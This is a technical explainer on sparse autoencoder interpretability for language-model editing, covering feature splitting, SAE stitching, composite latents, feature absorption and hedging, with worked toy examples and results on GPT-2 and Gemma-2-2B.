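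Testing every combination of latents this way would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues use a shortcut. For each latent in the larger SAE, they find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one:

$$s_j = \max_i \frac{d_j \cdot d_i^{\,\text{small}}}{\lVert d_j \rVert\,\lVert d_i^{\,\text{small}} \rVert}$$

This is the maximum cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a direction at right angles to all the others. A latent that scores below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma) counts as new, and one that scores above it counts as overlapping. Leask and colleagues call these "novel" and "reconstruction" latents.

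Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the same work, show how well the shortcut agrees with the direct test. They added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE, one at a time:

| Maximum cosine with the smaller SAE | Adding the latent lowers the error | Adding the latent raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (new) | 628 | 29 |
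| Above 0.7 (overlapping) | 281 | 598 |

The "new" label is right for about 96% of the latents that get it. The "overlapping" label is less reliable, since about a third of those latents lower the smaller SAE's error and so carry at least some information it was missing. Adding all 657 new latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

One of the new latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The three most similar latents in the smaller dictionary concern suggesting and noting, certainty ("surely", "no doubt"), and protection, and none has a cosine above 0.36 with it. The small SAE's error is 0.59 higher when the "make sure" latent is active than when it is inactive, compared with a difference of 0.29 for the larger SAE. So the smaller dictionary seems to lose something on those inputs that the three related latents don't make up for.

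#### Swapping groups

Large-SAE latents that overlap with small-SAE latents have to replace them rather than being added alongside them. Leask and colleagues link a small-SAE latent to a large-SAE latent whenever their cosine similarity exceeds the threshold. Latents connected by these links, directly or through others, form a group. In each swap, the researchers remove a group's small-SAE latents and insert its large-SAE latents. Most swaps raise the error when made alone, but nearly all reduce L0, because the new latents represent similar information with fewer of them firing.

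Leask and colleagues could move gradually from the 768-latent SAE to the 1,536-latent one by adding the new latents and then swapping the groups, and could continue in the same way through 3,072 and 6,144 latents to 12,288. A group with one latent from each SAE is essentially the same latent in both dictionaries. A group with one latent from the smaller SAE and several from the larger one is a split. Groups with several latents from the smaller SAE are harder to interpret, and they led Leask and colleagues to look for composites.

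An editor can use a group as a list of candidate latents. If the small dictionary has one good latent for the concept, its group contains the latents in the large dictionary that point in similar directions. Some may be unrelated to the concept, because the links use decoder directions and ignore when each latent fires. Leask and colleagues found that similarity in direction and similarity in firing mostly agree in GPT-2 when the cosine is above 0.5. But in Li's comparison of training runs on image models, many latents paired by direction changed the output quite differently, so similar directions don't guarantee similar effects.

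#### How much the threshold decides

Bussmann and Leask describe the threshold of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary. It lies near the point where most latents switch from lowering the error to raising it, and that point was lower for Gemma. Anyone who stitches SAEs on a new model should therefore set the threshold by measuring the errors for a sample of latents, instead of copying 0.7.

The division into new and overlapping latents reflects dictionary size, not just random variation between training runs. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents counted as overlapping at the 0.7 threshold. Based on the figures above, 57% of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE counted as overlapping when it was compared with the 768-latent one.

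Stitching can also combine latents from SAEs of different sizes into one dictionary. Bussmann and Leask started with the 768-latent SAE, added the new latents from each larger one in turn, and retrained the decoder. The result had 40,214 latents and rebuilt activations more accurately than the ordinary SAE with 98,304, but with many more latents firing at once. An intermediate version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288. Bussmann and Leask didn't test these mixed dictionaries on specific tasks, so it isn't known whether they are better for editing.

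#### What a broad latent leaves behind

A split matters even to an editor who plans to use the small dictionary. For example, Bussmann and Leask report that the 768-latent SAE has one latent for the days of the week, while the 49,152-latent SAE has latents for individual days, plus some that cover several. The broad latent's direction is close to the average of the single-day directions.

Zeroing the broad latent would therefore subtract roughly what the days have in common, while most of what distinguishes Monday from Tuesday would remain in other latents or in the error term. This edit could be enough to stop the model from identifying a word as the name of a day, but perhaps not to stop it from predicting which day comes next. Even if a single latent fires on every case, removing it may not remove the whole concept.

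### Why larger dictionaries learn "blue square"

In the earlier toy example, a small SAE has six latents for colours and shapes, and a larger one has nine for their combinations. These nine composite latents show how latents can merge as a dictionary grows.

To compare the sparsity penalties, let each colour and each shape have its own direction of length 1, all at right angles, and let a blue square have the activation vector

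$$x = d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$$

In the small SAE, both latents fire at strength 1, so the penalty is $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$. In the large SAE, the "blue square" latent has the direction $(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps its length at 1. It has to fire at strength $\sqrt{2}$ to rebuild the vector, so the penalty is $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$. Both SAEs reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the penalty is about 29% lower with the composite latent.

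The nine-latent dictionary has the lower loss even if colour and shape are independent, with all nine combinations equally common. Composite latents therefore don't show that the model itself treats "blue square" as a unit.

Removing "blue" from the two dictionaries gives very different results:

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that fire on a blue square | 1 colour, 1 shape | 1 composite |
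| Sparsity penalty | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |
| Latents to ablate for "blue" | 1 | 3 |
| What remains of a blue square | $d_{\text{square}}$ | Nothing |

If the nine combinations are equally common, the edit in the larger dictionary erases the shape of a third of all objects. A classifier that reads shape from the activations would fall from 100% accuracy to about 78% at best, because it would have to guess among three shapes for every blue object. With the smaller dictionary, it would stay at 100%. The difference in dictionary size grows with the number of colours and shapes. With 20 colours and 30 shapes, a dictionary that uses two latents per object needs 50 latents, while one that uses a single latent per object needs 600, and removing a colour from it means ablating 30 of them.

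Real dictionaries contain a mixture of new latents and composites, because a spare latent can reduce the loss in two ways. It can represent a concept that the SAE has been missing, which lowers the reconstruction error, or it can combine concepts that the SAE already represents, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Which option reduces the loss more depends on how common the missing concept and the combination are. Enlarging a dictionary to find a missing concept may therefore also turn a usable latent for another concept into a set of composites.

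The example also shows a weakness in the cosine threshold. "Blue square" has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707, with both "blue" and "square", so it narrowly counts as overlapping at a threshold of 0.7. A composite of three equal parts has a cosine of only 0.577 with each part, so it would count as new even though it contains nothing new. Such latents can't have been common when the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536, because nearly all the latents labelled new did lower the error. They could matter more when one dictionary is many times larger than the other.

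### Does splitting ever stop?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that splitting would stop once a dictionary was large enough to reach the true features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that splitting would continue until every data point had its own latent, except that points lying in the same direction could share one.

The reasoning is the blue-square calculation in general form. Suppose two latents with different directions fire at strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$ on some input. A single latent that points along their sum can replace them without any loss of accuracy, and it needs a strength of only

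$$\lVert a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 \rVert < a_1 + a_2$$

because the direct route to a point is shorter than a route with a bend in it. With latents in unlimited supply, the loss always allows this replacement.

Dorrell also explains why a dictionary tends not to keep a broad latent alongside a narrower version of it. Suppose a dictionary has a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that fires only when "dog" does. Let $q$ be the labrador latent's activation minus its average, divided by the absolute value of the lowest value of that difference. In the best possible dictionary, $-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder directions, must lie within the range of $q$ when "dog" is inactive. But "labrador" is then inactive too, so $q$ is always −1. The condition therefore requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents would have to point in the same direction.

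A dictionary can avoid the problem by replacing "dog" with a separate latent for each breed, since these never fire together. It can also keep "dog" but stop it from firing on labradors, which is called feature absorption. In either case, the model may well still represent dogs in general. The training objective is enough to explain why a broad latent disappears from a larger dictionary, so an editor can't conclude from its absence that the model has no broad feature.

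This theory covers an idealised problem in which the encoder can compute anything. A real SAE has a simple encoder and far fewer latents than data points, so it stops well short of one latent per input. Still, when Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small, there were no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of web text used to train the SAE. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. In some pairs that fire separately in English web text, one latent acts as a narrower version of the other in these other texts. An editor who has worked out how a concept splits in one kind of text should therefore check the split again in the text where the edit will run.

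### Taking "Einstein" apart

If larger dictionaries contain composites, it should be possible to break those composites down. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. It represents each direction as a sum of a few "meta-latents".

They trained the meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. It had 2,304 meta-latents, of which an average of four were active for each direction. A latent that fires on Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. One for rugby broke down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

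To test whether such descriptions hold up beyond hand-picked examples, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of a random sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary small SAE. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an SAE of comparable size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. After they retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many latents in the large dictionary can be partly decomposed into latents from a smaller one.

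The decomposition is only partial, because the meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The other 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein and not to German scientists in general. Bricken and colleagues also suggest that features with similar effects on the output have similar directions, so "Einstein" may point partly towards "scientist" because both make the same next words more likely. The decomposition describes the geometry of the dictionary and doesn't show that the model assembles Einstein from these parts.

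Overlap between latent directions affects an edit, whatever caused the overlap. Zeroing the Einstein latent subtracts its whole direction, including the parts it shares with "scientist" and "Germany". Since the latent fires only on text about Einstein, other scientists should be unaffected. A company that wants to remove Einstein's biography might want those shared parts removed too. But if the target is "Germany", the Einstein latent contains a small part of it, and the latents for many other German people and places may as well. Ablating only the latent that best matches "Germany" would leave those parts in place, and ablating all the latents that contain them would damage a lot of unrelated knowledge.

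### A two-valued attribute spread over ten latents

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found a split that follows no recognisable categories, unlike "Einstein", whose parts people can name. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had shown that the model relies on three attributes of the sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. The names can come in only two orders, so two latents could represent that attribute.

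Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on sentences in which a model has to copy one of the names. These SAEs often used ten or more latents for the order of the names. Each latent fired on a small subset of the sentences with the same name order, the subsets hardly overlapped, and none had a clear meaning. This happened in the part of the model that determines which name it copies, even though the SAEs could have used the extra latents for other attributes.

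Overfitting doesn't fully explain this split, because the latents for name order were more alike across random seeds and training sentences than chance would predict. Makelov and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a toy model with data in two round clouds of points. A wide SAE with suitable random directions reached a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cloud, at any strength of the sparsity penalty and even with unlimited data. So a larger dictionary can divide a simple concept in ways that no one would think to look for, and an editor who searches for latents by reading their descriptions could easily miss most of the ten.

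#### What happened to the edits

Makelov and colleagues then tested whether they could change one attribute without changing the others. As a benchmark, they built a labelled direction for each value of each attribute by averaging the activations of all sentences with that value and subtracting the overall average. Swapping one labelled direction for another changed the model's answer in the intended way in more than 80% of cases.

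Each SAE edit removed and added a small set of latents, chosen to bring the activations as close as possible to those of the target sentence. When allowed two, four or six latents, edits using SAEs trained on the task's own sentences could change the name order, but they changed the non-repeated name only slightly. The most successful edits also removed more of the activation than edits using the labelled directions did.

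Six latents were enough, even though ten or more share the attribute, probably because the latents fire on different sentences and only a few are active in any one. An edit for a single sentence only has to change those few, while a permanent ablation would need the full set because it has to work on every sentence.

SAEs trained on general web text did much worse. Edits often had to change 32 or more of their latents to have a clear effect, and some of those edits removed nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed, which is closer to overwriting the activation than to editing it. These SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on the task whose decoder directions were frozen at random values. Splitting may have contributed, but it can't be the only cause, because the web-text SAEs also reconstructed the task's activations poorly.

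Newer designs reduced the problem. In the version of the paper published a year later, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) added TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. When they trained these on the task's sentences, exchanging one latent for another came close to matching edits made with the labelled directions. This result doesn't clearly extend to general-purpose dictionaries. On another task, which used a small story-writing model and TopK SAEs trained on ordinary stories, exchanging up to eight latents still didn't achieve the full effect of the labelled directions.

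In the 2025 version, Makelov and colleagues also warn against judging an edit by the number of latents it changes. An SAE with about 100,000 latents could have a separate latent for every combination of the two names and their order. Swapping one latent for another would then produce any sentence's activation perfectly, but it would replace all three attributes at once. They therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. Comparisons of edits across dictionaries of different sizes should include this measure too, because one latent can represent a colour in one dictionary and an entire object in another.

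### Counting splits with a sparse probe

Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can do well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature into several latents. An editor therefore has to look for splits directly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a test that needs only one dictionary and a set of labelled examples. The test relies on a sparse probe, a linear classifier limited to a few chosen latents.

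Take the concept "starts with L". Chanin and colleagues first train a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and rank the latents by the size of their weights. They then train a new probe on the top latent alone, another on the top two, and so on up to fifteen. Each probe gets an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tokens it flags that do start with L) and recall (the share of L tokens that it flags):

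$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An additional latent was counted as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. This threshold was chosen after looking at clear examples, where F1 rose by between 0.05 and 0.1.

In one Gemma 2 2B SAE with about 16,000 latents, the score for the letter L rose clearly when the probe used two latents instead of one. The two were latent 7112, which fires on tokens starting with a lower-case l, and latent 7657, which fires on tokens starting with a capital L. For the letter N, a second latent made little difference.

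If the specification for "starts with L" covers both upper and lower case, the editor should ablate both latents. If it covers only capitals, the split helps, because the editor can ablate latent 7657 and leave lower-case words alone. Chanin and colleagues say that splits like this one aren't necessarily a problem, since the latents are easy to identify and either level of detail may be useful. They also found that splits were more frequent in SAEs with a lower L0, so two dictionaries of the same size can divide a concept differently.

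The threshold of 0.03 makes the test less sensitive to small pieces of a concept. If one latent covers 95% of the cases and never fires by mistake, its F1 is 0.974, so a second latent that covers the remaining 5% can raise the score by only 0.026, and the test detects no split. The same problem affects concepts that have split into many pieces. If twenty latents each cover 5% of the cases, the seventeenth raises F1 from 0.889 to 0.919, just enough to count, but the eighteenth raises it only to 0.947. Even without the limit of fifteen, the test would stop there and leave 15% of the concept uncovered.

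An editor who needs a complete removal should therefore use a lower threshold and also check recall for each subtopic in the specification.

Adding more latents may not close the gap. None of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested on Gemma had a first-letter latent that matched a linear probe trained on the model's full activations. In some of the missed cases, none of the latents the test identified activated, although the model could still spell the word.

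## Finding what a latent misses or mixes in: absorption and hedging

Suppose an editor zeroes the latent for "starts with S" and the model can still give the first letter of "short". Feature absorption can cause this, because the latent for the word "short" may also encode its first letter. Dictionaries with too few latents have a different fault, feature hedging, in which a latent for one feature also contains part of another that tends to occur with it. People usually choose latents by reading the texts on which they fire most strongly, but this doesn't reliably reveal either fault.

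### A toy model of absorption

To study absorption, Chanin and colleagues first built a case in which they knew the true features. They used four features, represented by perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, always at strength 1. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four latents learned all four correctly.

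The researchers then made the second feature fire only when the first did, while keeping its overall rate at 5%. The first feature was now a parent and the second its child, like "starts with S" and "short". The SAE learned these two latents for them:

| Latent | Fires when | Direction it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | The parent is present and the child is absent | Parent |
| Child's latent | The child is present | Parent plus child |

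The other two features, which still fired independently, kept their correct latents. The parent's latent also adds exactly the right direction, but its encoder switches it off whenever the child appears. An editor who only compares directions will miss this fault.

#### Why training favours this

To show why, Chanin and colleagues describe a range of dictionaries with a single number, $\delta$, that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). If $p$ is the parent's direction and $c$ the child's, the two latents are:

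| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Child's latent | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

When the parent occurs alone, its latent fires at 1 and the child's stays at 0. When both features occur, the parent's latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child's at 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

This is correct for every $\delta$, which leaves only the sparsity penalty to separate the options. In the toy model the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, so the average total activation is

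$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2-\delta) = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$$

Full absorption lowers the total from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof exaggerates this drop because it lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1. With all directions fixed at length 1, the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the total only falls to about 0.27. It still falls at every step, for the same reason that "blue square" gave a lower total than "blue" plus "square".

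Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this family of dictionaries, so it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary shows absorption. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of the k slots for active latents so another latent can use it. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a toy TopK SAE.

### What zero ablation leaves behind

In the toy model, zeroing the parent's latent removes the parent on the 20% of inputs where it occurs alone. The edit has no effect on the 5% where the child is also present, because the latent is already zero there. It therefore misses one in five of the parent's occurrences, all involving the same child.

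Zeroing the child's latent as well would destroy whatever was specific to the child. A better repair is to subtract only the part of the child's latent that points along the parent's direction:

$$x' = x - f_P\,d_P - f_C\,(d_C \cdot p)\,p$$

Here $f_P$ and $f_C$ are the two activations, and $d_P$ and $d_C$ are the two decoder directions. Under full absorption, $d_C = (p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ and the child's latent has activation $\sqrt{2}$, so the last term equals $p$.

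| Edit | What remains of $p$ | What remains of $p + c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the parent's latent | Nothing | $p + c$ |
| Zero both latents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Zero the parent's latent and project $p$ out of the child's | Nothing | $c$ |

The repair is exact because $p$ and $c$ are at right angles. In a real model they will usually overlap a little. If their cosine were 0.3, the child's latent would have a component of 1.3 along the parent's direction, and the repair would leave $c - 0.3p$, removing a small part of the child too.

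### The word "short" in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of absorption in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most of these words but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fires on that word instead.

To see whether latent 1085 also encoded the starting letter, they compared it with a linear probe for words that start with S. The probe's weights estimate the parent's direction. Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so the two latents add similar amounts along the probe direction.

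They then gave the model a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of "short". They measured the logit (the model's raw score) for the correct letter minus the average logit for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and ablated only what was left, there was no significant effect on the spelling.

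The second ablation subtracts everything except the parent's direction, which is the opposite of the repair above. The result is good evidence that this direction carries the information about the letter, but it doesn't test whether the repaired model would still process the meaning of "short" correctly. The geometry gives some reason to think it would. With a cosine of 0.12, the parent's direction accounts for only about 1.4% of the squared length of what latent 1085 adds, and the repair would leave the rest unchanged.

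In another experiment, they used one latent per letter, zeroing the latent for a word's first letter and turning on the latent for a randomly chosen letter. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, this edit often made the model give the new letter, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Dictionaries with about 16,000 latents did better than those with about 65,000. Absorption would produce this pattern, although the experiment didn't isolate it as the cause.

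#### Partial absorption

A latent can fire on every example of a concept and still carry only part of it. Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in the toy model by slightly varying the parent's strength. With parent and child both at strength 1, the parent's latent fired at only 0.22, and the child's latent supplied the rest. Zeroing the parent's latent would therefore leave 78% of the parent in place. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent did not fire.

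They also tried a looser relationship, in which the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent then fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. The repair is risky in this case because the child's latent still adds about 0.3 of the parent's direction when the child occurs alone. Projecting that out would push the activations to −0.3 along that direction, where they should be at zero.

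### Measuring how often absorption happens

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption across a whole dictionary with the absorption rate. For each letter, they first use sparse probing to find the main latent, or several if the letter has split. They then look for tokens on which all of these are silent but the linear probe correctly detects the letter. On those tokens, they estimate the effect of ablating each latent that fires. A token counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest harmful effect meets two conditions:

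- its cosine with the probe is above 0.025
- its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent

The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number on which the probe correctly detects the letter. If the probe correctly detects 1,000 tokens that start with S, the main latent misses 200 of them, and 120 of those meet both conditions, the rate is 12%.

The researchers chose both thresholds by inspecting examples. They report that any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, or any lead between 0.5 and 3.0, should work about equally well. Most of the absorbing latents they found had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe.

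The rate is probably too low, because it ignores cases where two latents share the letter or the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues suggest a looser version that replaces the ablation with the share of the probe direction that each latent supplies. This version works at every layer and can count several latents together, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information in those latents.

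Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate rose with dictionary size and fell as L0 increased. According to Shi and colleagues, the highest average rates were about 0.35, and nobody has estimated how often the measure gives false positives. All these figures come from spelling and may be quite different for a person's biography or a field of biology.

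L0 also affects how safe and complete an edit to the main latents is. At low L0, they rarely fire on the wrong words but miss many of the right ones, so zeroing them tends to be safe but incomplete. At high L0, they miss fewer of the right words but fire on more of the wrong ones.

### Absorbing latents are often not children

An editor who looks for absorbing latents by listing narrower versions of the concept, as the "short" case suggests, would miss most of them, according to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats each latent as the set of tokens on which it fires and compares these sets in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. None of the 7,067 absorbing latents had a set inside the main latent's set, and about half of the tokens on which they fired didn't start with the relevant letter.

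In one SAE with about 4,000 latents, the main latent for "starts with S" missed 682 test tokens, and latent 2108 absorbed 306 of them. Latent 2108 fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, so it responds to "RestController" and "isStatic" as well as "stasis". An editor who projects "starts with S" out of this latent should do so only on words that start with S, because the subtraction would otherwise distort many other words.

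Absorption can also involve many latents. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents, Zhang and colleagues found about 79 absorbing latents per letter, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Most of these latents represented a word or word stem, often together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem".

Across all the SAEs, absorption explained only 19% of the tokens that the main latents missed. The main latents missed many Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber" because the model itself represents their first letter weakly. The sparsest ReLU SAEs sometimes had no latent for a letter at all. Neither kind of miss involves an absorbing latent that could be repaired.

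For 55% of the combinations of SAE and letter, the best-fitting latent covered nearly all the right tokens but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as it should have. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests that it represents something like "B near the start". Zeroing it would disturb words that should stay unchanged under the specification.

### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

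Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that small dictionaries tend to mix correlated features together.

Their simplest example has the same parent and child as before, but the SAE has only one latent. Ideally, that latent would represent only the parent. Instead, it learned a mixture in which the child's component was about a quarter the size of the parent's, in both the encoder and the decoder.

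Squared error explains this. Suppose the latent points at an angle $\theta$ away from the parent and towards the child. Ignoring the sparsity penalty and the constants, and using the same direction for encoder and decoder, the average error is smallest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.20} = 0.5$$

The 0.05 is the share of inputs with both features, and the 0.20 is the share with the parent alone. These give an angle of about 13° and a child component 0.24 times the parent's, close to what the SAE learned. Mixing in the child lowers the squared error from 0.050 to 0.038, because squaring penalises large errors most. A latent that ignores the child makes a large error whenever the child appears, while a mixed latent makes smaller errors on every input.

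Zeroing the mixed latent has these effects:

| Input | What remains after the edit |
|---|---|
| $p$ | $0.05p - 0.22c$ |
| $p + c$ | $-0.17p + 0.72c$ |

When the parent occurs alone, the edit removes almost all of it but also introduces a negative amount of the child. When both occur, it removes too much of the parent and more than a quarter of the child. The edit would still score highly on a test of the parent alone.

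Hedging can also occur between features that aren't parent and child. Chanin and colleagues found that a latent also mixes two features that tend to occur together, though a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this. If the features occur together less often than chance, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other, and a stronger penalty doesn't help. When the features were independent, the latent didn't mix them.

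A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if its L0 is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) demonstrates this using an SAE limited to an L0 of 1.8 and data with five features, of which two are active on average. The latents for four of the features also contained a positive or negative amount of the fifth, depending on the sign of its correlation with them, and none of it when the correlation was zero.

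#### Detecting hedging in a language model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the hedging researchers used an indirect test. They took a trained SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the extra latents. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. The hedging degree is the average size of this change:

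$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\Delta_i, \text{new})\rVert - \lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\Delta_i, \text{random})\rVert\Big)$$

$L$ is the number of old latents, and $\Delta_i$ is the difference between latent $i$'s decoder directions in the two SAEs. The formula measures how much of that difference lies along the new latents' directions, then subtracts the amount expected from random directions. Absorption shouldn't affect the result, because it leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged.

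Chanin and colleagues tested dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. L0 affected hedging less than dictionary size did. In a separate test, they added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent learned to represent links to CSS files, which control how web pages look. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links.

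The two faults compare as follows:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relationship needed | One feature occurs only, or nearly only, with the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | One for only one of the features |
| Gets worse with | More latents | Fewer latents |
| Effect of zeroing the main latent | Part of the concept remains | Part of another feature goes too |

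Changing the dictionary size therefore reduces one fault but worsens the other. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reduce absorption but show more hedging in the small dictionaries.

### Which sets of features can stay separate?

Dorrell's theory of optimal dictionaries accounts for both absorption and hedging. It identifies the sets of features that can have one latent each, where no small change would lower the loss. Features that vary freely, regardless of each other, form one such set. For example, a text can be in French or not and about football or not, and each property can take its full range of values when the other is absent.

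Categories that never overlap, such as "mammal" and "fish", can also stay separate. If at least half of all inputs belong to none of the categories, this is possible regardless of the angles between the categories' directions.

A parent and its child, like "dog" and "labrador", fit neither description. Absorption turns such a pair into categories that don't overlap. For example, "starts with S" and "short" become "starts with S but isn't short" and "short". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one piece is "everything else".

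The theory also predicts hedging, in which a parent feature's latent mixes in a child feature that has no latent of its own. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" latent must take on some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are at right angles. A missing feature that varies freely while the existing latents are off can instead remain in the reconstruction error.

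These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a set of latents to be the best one. But they suggest that more training won't remove the gaps, since the gaps help lower the loss.

### Is absorption a defect?

Chanin and colleagues regard absorption as a defect because it makes a latent look more reliable than it is. They worry that in high-stakes uses someone might rely on a latent to detect deception without knowing that it doesn't activate in certain contexts. Absorption is clearly a defect in the toy model, because the true features are known and the SAE had enough latents to represent them.

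The case is less clear in a language model. An absorbing dictionary can rebuild the activations just as accurately with fewer active latents, which is what it was trained to do. Zhang and colleagues describe absorption in Gemma as an overlap between two of the SAE's own concepts, such as "S near the start" and "st anywhere", where the more specific one takes precedence. Shi and colleagues add that the model may merge correlated features. A latent that does the same would then describe the model correctly, even if it doesn't match the human category.

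Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a shared direction is the cheaper description of a family of features. In their model, each child's direction is the parent's plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$, and $k$ children are active at once. A separate latent for each child gives a perfect reconstruction but costs $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the price of each active latent. One latent for the parent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

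$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and three active children, the threshold is 0.375. If only one child is active, the parent's latent is never more efficient. This supports the view that dictionaries merge features when merging is efficient, but "absorption" here means almost the reverse of what it means in the "short" case, because the parent's latent replaces the children's instead of the child's latent replacing the parent's.

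The same researchers also edited the activations of a small model, Pythia-160m. Adding a parent's direction made the model favour the parent category, but adding a child's direction had the same median effect. It may therefore be hard to identify one direction as the parent's, as the projection repair requires.

For an edit, the specification mostly settles this argument. If it requires the model to lose first-letter information for every word that starts with S, an edit that spares "short" has failed, however efficient the dictionary is. The efficiency view still helps the editor know what to expect. A latent's firing pattern reflects what was efficient to encode, so the editor should also look for the concept's direction in other latents.

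### Checking one chosen latent

These steps check a single latent before an edit relies on it. They need labelled examples of the concept and of its close neighbours, which the specification should already provide.

1. **Train a linear probe for the concept on the full activations.** Test it on examples that it hasn't seen, with a separate score for each subtopic. If the probe fails on a subtopic, the model may represent that part weakly or in a form that isn't linear, and the remaining steps won't say much about it.

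2. **List the examples that the latent misses.** Include those where it fires much more weakly than usual, since partial absorption is easy to overlook. Group them by subtopic and by word, because absorption tends to produce clusters.

3. **Find out what carries the concept in those examples.** For each active latent, calculate its share of the activation's component along the probe direction $p$:

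$$s_i = \frac{f_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

If the activation has a component of 4 along $p$, a latent that fires at 25 and has a cosine of 0.12 with $p$ supplies 3 of it, or 75%. The reconstruction error's share is worth calculating too, because zeroing more latents won't help if that share is large.

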